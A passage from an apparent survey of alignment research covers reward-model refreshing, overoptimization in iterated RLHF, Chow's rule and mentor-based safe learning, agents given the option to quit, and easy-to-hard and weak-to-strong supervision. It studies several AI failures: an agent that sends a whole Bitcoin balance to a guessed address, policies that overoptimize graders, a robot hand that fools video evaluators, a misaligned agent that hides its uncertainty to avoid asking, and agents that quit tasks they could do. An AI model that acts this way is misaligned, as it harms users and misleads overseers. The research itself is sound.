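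This is why distribution shift does little harm when the stakes are low. Suppose a new tax law takes effect, and people start asking the assistant about it. It may answer badly until retraining on judgments of those answers corrects the problem, but each bad answer costs at most 10 dollars. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy is giving now, so it didn't need to predict good answers about the law before it existed. The theorem compares the system with a fixed alternative, so it does assume that some single model would do well both before and after the change.

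A long delay makes Christiano's formula very weak, because it guarantees nothing until T exceeds $k^2$. For a service that gives a million answers a day and retrains weekly, that would take about 134,000 years. In the convex case, a better limit comes from treating each week as one large decision worth up to ρk. There are T/k such decisions, so the limit becomes

$$\rho k \sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}$$

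After a year, this is about 14% of ρ per answer.

The argument also assumes that developers can compute the value of each output exactly. Christiano accepts that they can't, since some effects take years to appear, so he aims only to do as well as an aligned model would, judged by the best current expectations. He uses the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, but this doesn't solve the problem.

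Neural networks are also not convex, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold. If training can't find the best possible parameters, that limits the aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. He considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with this, but would change his mind if new evidence went against it.

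### Refreshing a grader with expert critiques

Ye and Benton, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the loop on tasks that people can judge, though judging them takes an expert's time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment on a proposed AI alignment project. In place of human experts, stronger Claude models critiqued each story or plan and scored it out of 100. A cheaper grader, built from the same model as the policy, supplied the rewards during training.

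Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 of them and raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain other methods achieved with fewer expert judgments, and how many times fewer they used.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never refreshed | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions after each round | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
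| Fine-tuned on fresh critiques | 100% with 3 times fewer, or about 80% with up to 20 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The grader that was not updated thus gained only about 3 points on stories and 7 on plans, even though Ye and Benton used the expert to choose when to stop. New instructions helped with stories but not with plans. Fine-tuning worked far better but needed a large first batch, because training on a small number of critiques at first made the story grader agree less with the expert. The version that fully closed the gap on stories used 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 training steps.

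In a follow-up test that separates the grader's quality from the policy's history, the team trained new story-writing policies from scratch, each against a grader from a different round. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained policy, but after several hundred training steps, the later graders agreed with the expert more than the first one did. A test on only the untrained policy's stories would have missed this difference. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, while the first, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later graders had also learned from more critiques, which may explain part of the difference.

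Training the grader on scores alone worked much worse than training it on critiques. Policies quickly overoptimized the score-only grader, even though it had as many judgments to learn from as the most successful version. Each refresh sharply improved its agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the improvement disappeared within a few hundred steps. Many rules can fit a score of 62, because the score doesn't show whether the story lost points for clichés or for a plot that makes no sense. A critique narrows down the possible rules, and its reasons can apply to stories that nobody has judged. Consistent with this, a grader that learned from critiques without scores did as well as one that learned from both. The act of writing a critique before scoring may also have helped the grader.

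Selecting stories for feedback where the grader's scores varied, or where it disagreed with the expert, did not improve the grading instructions. This differs from the DeepMind result, perhaps because the instructions could incorporate only five or ten critiques at a time. The study used two tasks, one or two runs per method and a language model as the expert, so the exact savings may not carry over to human judges.

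### Getting back from overoptimization

Updating the reward model may not repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model and used a much larger reward model in place of a human judge. In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest batch. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

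Those results come from restarting each round at the reference policy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy still writes, so if the policy produces eight versions of the same bad story, even a perfect grader has no good story to reward.

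Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so when they updated the grader's instructions, they collected 100 expert judgments every 50 steps to catch a decline early. Quality could collapse suddenly as the writing became incoherent, too long or full of invented facts. Even continuous feedback doesn't prevent this. The online methods that Asghari and colleagues started from also collapsed after enough batches, which they fixed by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

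These results are evidence against treating neural networks as if they were convex. In a convex problem, a bad starting point slows learning but never leaves the learner permanently stuck. Restarting from the reference policy keeps the policy from getting stuck, but it loses the policy's progress every round. The problem may come from these particular reinforcement learning methods, and the models were small, so the results weaken Christiano's assumption but don't refute it.

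### What new judgments can't fix

The loop can continue through many versions of a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built between January 2024 and September 2025 for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team collected new conversations and judgments, refitted its reward models and trained the next version. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased how much people used the product. The team writes that each step must be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

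That is about one version every six weeks, with millions of conversations in between. A version's mistakes can recur throughout that time. Developers can retrain more often, but Asghari and colleagues note that this becomes expensive if each round trains new models from scratch.

Expert time is often a tighter limit than computing. The smallest successful setup for research plans used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more for each refresh. If an expert needs half an hour to assess a plan, the first batch alone takes 1,500 hours. Having experts judge only a random sample of outputs takes less of their time but leaves more mistakes uncorrected for longer.

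Fresh judgments also repeat any error the judges share. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's preferences are the true ones, and point out that if they aren't, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead of the true ones. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes how repeated rounds of finetuning could gradually strengthen a trait such as sycophancy, though users may stop preferring it once it becomes extreme. Meta's main measure is how much people use the product, which could reward habits that users would later regret.

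Low stakes don't remove this problem. Christiano himself describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people didn't understand the steps. Having people judge more outputs would not help, because they couldn't understand those outputs either.

The argument also fails when decisions have large or lasting effects. If the help desk's assistant could delete a customer's only backup, ρ might be 10 million dollars instead of 10 dollars, and the limit after 100 million answers would be 10 trillion dollars. Small decisions can also become high-stakes together. One bad trade by an automated system may be harmless, but if thousands of copies make the same trade before anyone can retrain them, the last ones may crash the market. The worst mistake would be one that stops people from judging or retraining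 the system, because later feedback could never correct it.

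## What a system should do where its objective is silent

When a single mistake could be irreversible, the low-stakes argument doesn't apply, and a careful developer may decide not to trust the reward model's scores. But the system still has to act, and if the developer hasn't chosen a fallback, it will follow its existing habits.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated request to move a user's whole Bitcoin balance to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An AI agent with ordinary instructions assumes that the first is the main one and sends everything there. Another agent, which has the option to quit, notices the ambiguity, reasons that being helpful means completing the task, and sends the money anyway. The paper calls this a "compulsion to act". Nobody chose it as a rule for ambiguous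 transfers, and it may come from training that rewarded finished tasks.

### Four fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. The Bitcoin transfer could have waited, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* therefore uses "abstaining" for any safe behavior, even one that achieves little. A self-driving car might abstain by pulling over. Somebody has to find such a behavior in advance, and some situations may not have one.

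A system can instead follow its reference policy, which is roughly what a strong KL penalty makes a language model do. This works where earlier training covered the case, but reference policies have gaps too. For example, the Qwen and Llama policies that invented details about nonexistent studies already did so before reinforcement learning, so returning to the reference policy would not have stopped them.

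Imitating a person is safer if the person is careful and knows no more than the system does. The owner of the two Bitcoin wallets would pick an address without hesitation, and a system that imitated the owner would do the same without knowing which one was right.

A designer can reduce this danger by keeping several plausible models of the person. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and asks the person the rest of the time. Suppose one model predicts that the owner would pick the first of two addresses 90% of the time, and another predicts 10%. The system then picks each address 10% of the time and asks the other 80%. As long as one of the models is right, the system never takes an action more often than the person would.

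Asking a person can supply information that the system lacks, such as whether a coffee robot may break a vase. It doesn't help when a car has half a second to avoid a collision, or when the person doesn't know the answer either. A system that asks also needs a second fallback for the time before the answer arrives.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an assistant is about to pay an invoice and is 95% sure that it has the right account. Paying correctly saves the user 10 dollars' worth of time, a wrong payment costs 90 dollars, and asking the user costs 2 dollars. If the user always knows the answer, the three options are worth:

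- pay without asking: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 dollars
- ask first: 10 − 2 = 8 dollars
- do nothing: 0 dollars

The assistant should ask. If the user can't be reached, it should pay, because 5 dollars is better than nothing.

For a gain G, a loss L, a cost of asking c and a probability p of being right, acting is better than asking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{G + L}$$

and better than doing nothing when

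$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

The first condition is a version of *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could leave doubtful ones to a person. The rule usually assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and t to declining to answer. The machine should then answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − t.

A larger loss moves both thresholds closer to certainty. The table keeps the gain at 10 dollars and the cost of asking at 2 dollars.

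| Loss from a wrong action | Act instead of doing nothing above | Act instead of asking above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 50% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 98% |
| $9,990 | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| $999,990 | 99.999% | 99.9998% |

A mistake leads to a greater loss when it can't be reversed. If the bank can reverse a payment, a mistake may cause only some inconvenience, but a Bitcoin transfer to the wrong wallet loses the whole balance.

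The rule changes if the person can be wrong too. If the person is right with probability q, and a wrong answer does as much harm as the system's own mistake, q replaces 1 in the first formula. In the invoice example, if the user is right 97% of the time, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 98% to 95%.

The rule also works only with a trustworthy estimate of p. In the last row of the table, the system should act without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 500,000 cases. To establish an error rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.5 million similar cases with no mistakes.

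Language models carry some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and two coauthors tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, looking at the probability each model gave its chosen answer. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% were right about 90% of the time. Models tuned for chat were not, and the more capable ones were no better. But answers with a higher probability were still more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

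Suppose a model gives all its right answers a probability of 90% and all its wrong ones 80%. If it asks whenever the probability is below 98%, it will ask every time, although a threshold of 85% would separate right from wrong perfectly. A developer can find the better threshold using questions with known answers, but has few of these for unfamiliar cases.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

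Chow's rule treats each decision separately, but small risks add up when a single mistake can be catastrophic. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what the mentor would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through everything minus its own:

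$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The aim is that both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the chances $\mu_t$, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The mentor can make mistakes, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. The team suggests that it may be better to avoid the application if no mentor is almost always safe.

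The agent also needs some way to learn about situations where it hasn't asked. The team assumes *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L \|x - x'\|$$

Here L is a constant, not a loss. If L is 0.5 and two situations are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from one situation in the other adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

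Even with this assumption, the agent can be almost certain to fail. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million situations, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

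The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of situations. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would still avoid failure at least 60% of the time. But for any agent whose share of questions goes to zero, some number of sections between those limits makes the worst-case regret approach 1, so in general an agent must keep asking questions to avoid almost certain failure in the worst case.

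### How asking can become rare

The impossible case requires a mentor whose choices follow no pattern across sections. The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a family that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if the adversary can't choose each situation too precisely. The tea robot's speed limits are an example of the second kind. If the adversary can choose only a spread-out range and the speed is drawn from it at random, most speeds will soon fall outside the narrowing gap between accepted and rejected ones.

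The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole family, and gives each candidate a weight. It then does the following in each situation:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, favoring those with high weights, and takes that candidate's action as a proposal.
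3. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the closest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts. If not, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.

A proposed action can fail the third step even in a familiar situation. If a driving mentor has always braked at crossings like this one, the agent asks before speeding up.

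The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the search limits how much each departure can cost. When a single number describes each situation, the number of wrong actions grows roughly as $T^{1/3}$, but the risk from each one shrinks as $T^{-2/3}$, because the agent demands closer matches when it expects a longer run. The total added risk therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. With n numbers per situation, it shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of questions as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

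| Numbers describing a situation | Situations | Share in which the agent asks | Added chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 52% | 27% |

With ten numbers the guarantee is already very weak, and describing a real situation may take thousands.

Local generalization is also extrapolation, but over a short range. The agent applies an approved action to a case where nobody approved it, and relies on its measure of distance to decide when that is safe. If a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous once it is wider than 3 millimeters, a measure that treats 3 and 3.1 millimeters as nearly the same would mislead the agent. The algorithm doesn't require the value of L or a description of how the measure works, but it needs correct distances.

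### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same situations, and only avoiding catastrophe counts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets actions determine which situations follow, never resets the agent, and requires it to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns a reward of 1, and the other to "Hell", where every later step earns 0. The agent can't learn which is which by trying them, because its first choice is permanent.

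Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success because no action there is better than any other. The newer definition compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell has high regret because it loses nearly all the reward it could have had.

The proof starts with any suitable algorithm that learns from constant feedback, adapts it to learn from occasional answers, and then adds the rule of asking when no close match exists. Finally, it shows that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in this way also earns reward. If the agent's total risk of going astray is at most R, it loses at most about R times the T rewards available.

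The result is the first guarantee of this kind for an unlimited number of situations, but it is again weak. If one number describes each situation, the bound on lost reward over $T$ steps grows as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, as before, that is about 3% of the total over a million steps. If ten numbers describe each situation, it is about 53%. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs exact distances between situations. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly improve the bounds, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

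### Abstaining without a mentor

Sometimes a system has no one to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can either commit, meaning follow its trained policy, or abstain for a reward of 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees the result only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

An agent that commits on the first step without checking how unfamiliar its situation is can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. In this result, unfamiliarity is the distance from one fully familiar point, where committing has a positive reward. The result also assumes that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations change.

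Caution also has limits. Suppose every situation is at distance T, and committing either earns 1 each time or loses about T. Trying once could lose as much as the whole run could earn, while never trying could forgo all those earnings, so no algorithm does well in both cases.

The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, the number of steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until it has evidence that committing does harm there. The agent therefore commits in untested cells by default, which is the opposite of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. It can do this because losses inside the region are limited. With a million steps and a rate of change of 1, a single commitment loses at most about 14.

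If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero, but this can take a very long time. When each situation is described by one number, and leaving out constants, the bound guarantees nothing useful over a million steps. Over a trillion steps, it limits the average regret to about 0.08 per step, plus the share of situations outside the trusted region, where the agent never learns whether it could have acted well.

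The trusted region also grows with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for an early loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no single error in their model is catastrophic for every run length T. This model fits a trading program better than a surgical robot, since a patient's death doesn't become acceptable just because the robot has many operations left to perform.

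### Noticing that the coin has moved

All these guarantees assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues had found that agents ran past the coin when it was no longer at the right-hand wall. They trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. In 1,000 levels with moved coins, the first agent could ask the expert which move to make next.

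Five versions asked when the agent's move probabilities suggested it was unsure. All five did better than never asking, but they mostly asked after the agent had reached the wall and found no coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal features did better than all five. So did asking at random, which roughly matched the detector. The team suspects random requests helped because more of them came early, before the agent had made a mistake.

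To find out how much better a system could do, the team trained two versions directly on the changed levels to decide when to ask. One saw the game screen and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal features and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Training never required the agent to track the coin, so a detector that relies on the agent's features may be unable to detect that the coin has moved.

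Plaut describes a follow-up experiment in which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely move had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the chance that it had asked grew with time. If that probability is 1%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking, while one still going after 200 steps has an 87% chance of having asked. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

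The time-based rule works because failing to find the coin makes a level last longer and waiting at the wall does no harm. If touching the wall killed the character, the request would often come too late. Plaut proposes this change to CoinRun to test methods when pursuing the wrong goal is harmful.

### Telling language agents that they may quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested a much simpler approach on 12 language models, using 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Every task had harmless but incomplete instructions, and the simulator was designed to create situations in which the agent would fail. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

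Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A longer instruction, which told them they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average. With the longer instruction, the agent in the Bitcoin example stops and asks which address to use. The table compares five of the models with and without the longer instruction.

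| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell by about a quarter, and the smallest Llama model never quit. GPT-5, the safest model without the instruction, became somewhat safer with it and quit only about one task in eight. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

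The safety gain is partly built into the scoring. An agent gets a full 3 for safety if it takes no risky action, so one that quits immediately always gets a perfect safety score. The small loss of helpfulness is therefore the more informative result. The team suggests that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. But all the tasks had missing information, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would quit clear, safe tasks. Plaut also points out that the gain may come from any reminder about safety rather than from the option to quit, and plans a comparison to separate the two.

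### Objections to relying on caution

CoinRun supports the objection that an agent may not notice an unfamiliar case. Plaut accepts that detecting such cases is an open problem and that the theorems assume a perfect solution to it. The language agents did somewhat better, perhaps because pretraining had taught them that Bitcoin transfers are irreversible and that two addresses are a reason to check. They may be much more reliable at recognizing dangers that people have written about than at recognizing new ones.

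Another objection is that people can't answer enough questions. Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day and asks for help with 1% of them. At two minutes per question, it needs about 42 people working eight-hour days. Plaut replies that this is still far less work than constant supervision, and that developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes settings if they can't supervise them at least partly. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway, which is one reason he studies agents that abstain without help. The theorems guarantee that questions become rarer, but only if the mentor's policy stays fixed and the agent can learn it. If people's standards change, the agent has to start asking again.

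A misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty to avoid asking, and Plaut agrees that this is likely. He wants developers to train agents to be uncertain about their true objective, so that asking helps the agents achieve it. He doesn't propose asking as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment.

Suppose an agent thinks the coin and the wall are equally likely to be its goal, reaching the right one is worth 10, and asking which is right subtracts 1. Going straight to either is worth 5 on average, while asking first is worth 9. An agent that is certain the wall is its goal expects 10 from going there and 9 from asking, so it doesn't ask. Plaut's proposal therefore depends on training that leaves the agent uncertain wherever human judgments don't determine the goal. Ordinary training on CoinRun produced an agent that apparently didn't represent the coin, so it could hardly have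 been uncertain whether the coin was the goal.

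## Trusting a learned objective on cases humans cannot judge

Asking people for more judgments doesn't help when they can't judge the case. Suppose a company wants an AI system to review a million lines of code for security flaws, but none of its engineers could tell a thorough review from one that missed something serious. A system that abstained whenever nobody could check its work would never do this review. The company has to either give up the task or trust the system to generalize from cases people could judge, much as Taylor's prediction engine would extend two weeks of reflection to ten.

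Researchers have tried several ways to make it reasonable to trust a learned objective on cases humans cannot judge. They need the right answers to test a method, so they choose tasks whose answers someone already knows and keep those answers out of training.

### Training on easy cases

The most direct approach is to train a model on human judgments of easy cases and use it on hard ones. This assumes that pretraining has given the model much of the knowledge that hard cases require, and that easy examples are enough to teach the model to use it.

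Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on four sets of questions, including school science and college mathematics. They gave a model easy examples, hard examples or none, tested all three versions on hard questions, and computed how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}$$

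If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. For Llama 2 70B, easy examples usually provided between 70% and 100% of the improvement. Easy examples can be the better choice when hard ones are difficult to label. In one test, they gave better results on hard questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

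The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues could measure this only because people had reliably labeled the college questions. They caution that the results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label, such as unsolved scientific problems.

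Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to reward models. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a reward model might generalize to hard problems better than a policy does. They trained a reward model to judge the steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. Training used no answers to these harder problems. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy after different kinds of training, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

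| Further training | Problems used | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO, rewarded for correct final answers | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO with the reward model | All | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO with the reward model | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO with the reward model | All | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The best versions solved 34.0% of all test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels, but most of the gain came from easy problems. On the hard problems, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is only three more solved out of about 260. With DPO, adding hard problems that only the reward model could grade made the policy worse at hard problems.

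The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its reward model score. This beat an unweighted vote, by a wider margin on harder problems. It also beat picking the single highest-scoring solution, perhaps because that choice exploits the reward model's errors more. These models were weak by current standards, but the results fit the earlier evidence that a reward model can rank ordinary samples well and still mislead a policy trained against it.

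In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues found less generalization than either of the 2024 studies did. They used the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks to rate the difficulty of the questions. Their formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two answers' scores.

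Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, a Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Seven models from two families showed broadly the same pattern.

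Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as grade level barely matched how difficult questions were for models, so the earlier "hard" sets probably contained many questions that were easy for models. Human difficulty is still the relevant measure for a developer who is running out of human labels, because it determines which tasks people can label. But a task beyond every human expert may well be hard for the model too, and in that case the newer results are the better guide.

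The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues only fine-tuned models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on graph problems, plain fine-tuning on easy problems was the only method that did not help with hard ones. Reinforcement learning generalized best, although accuracy still fell as problems became more complex.

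### Learning from a weaker judge

Easy-to-hard training relies on good judgments of easy cases, but a model can also be trained on unreliable judgments of hard cases. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 to study how people might supervise systems more capable than they are, using a small model's judgments in place of human ones.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers first train a small model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labels new examples, mistakes included, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

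$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor gets 60% of cases right, a larger student model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels gets 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues found a GPT-4-level student could recover a substantial fraction of the gap from a GPT-2-level supervisor's labels. For reward models, which had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

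A student can outdo the judge that supervises it if it already has a good idea of the right rule and the judge's mistakes are hard to predict. Suppose a weak judge labels 1,000 proofs as valid or invalid and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the student can't predict which proofs the judge will get wrong, so the best it can do is predict validity, which would make it right about nearly every proof. But suppose the judge accepted every proof by induction, and its 100 mistakes were the invalid ones. The rule "accept valid proofs and all proofs by induction" then fits the labels perfectly. A student that can recognize induction may learn this rule, and more labels from the same judge would only reinforce it.

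How long training continues also matters. In a theoretical analysis, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data are plentiful, a student can correct its supervisor's labels early in training and then get worse if training goes on too long. The post *What Values May an AI Learn?* similarly suggests instilling good values early and stopping training before the system learns to value reward directly. In both cases someone has to choose when to stop, which is difficult without right answers to measure progress against.

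In a later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report that plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors under distribution shift. Their method learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data and tended to give more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

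Other researchers try to select the trustworthy labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers data in which some groups are overrepresented, such as medical images from one kind of scanner, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct, but notes that students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. These methods still depend on the student's confidence or the learned measure of trust being reliable on the hard cases.

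### Judges with false beliefs

Human mistakes are often systematic, like the judge's mistakes about induction, because people act on what they believe happened. Lang and Forré recount an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to have grasped it.

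Lang and Forré propose modeling the evaluator's beliefs. If developers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can count the approval in favor of grasping balls instead of hovering in front of them. Formally, each behavior has a list of features. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature i is actually present, $\varepsilon_i$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator values it. Then

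$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i$$

Someone who knows the evaluator's beliefs and feedback may be able to solve for the values $R_i$, then use the actual features to compute the true value of behaviors the evaluator misjudged.

A simplified version of one of their examples has three working programs. The first has no security flaw, and the evaluator rates it 5. The second has a flaw that the evaluator misses, so it also gets a 5. The third has the same flaw, but the evaluator notices it and rates the program −5. This evaluator therefore values a working program at 5 points and a flaw at −10. The table shows what a developer would infer about the value of a flaw.

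| Ratings available | Inference if the developer ignores beliefs | Inference if the developer models beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two programs | 0 | Could be anything |
| All three programs | −5 | −10 |

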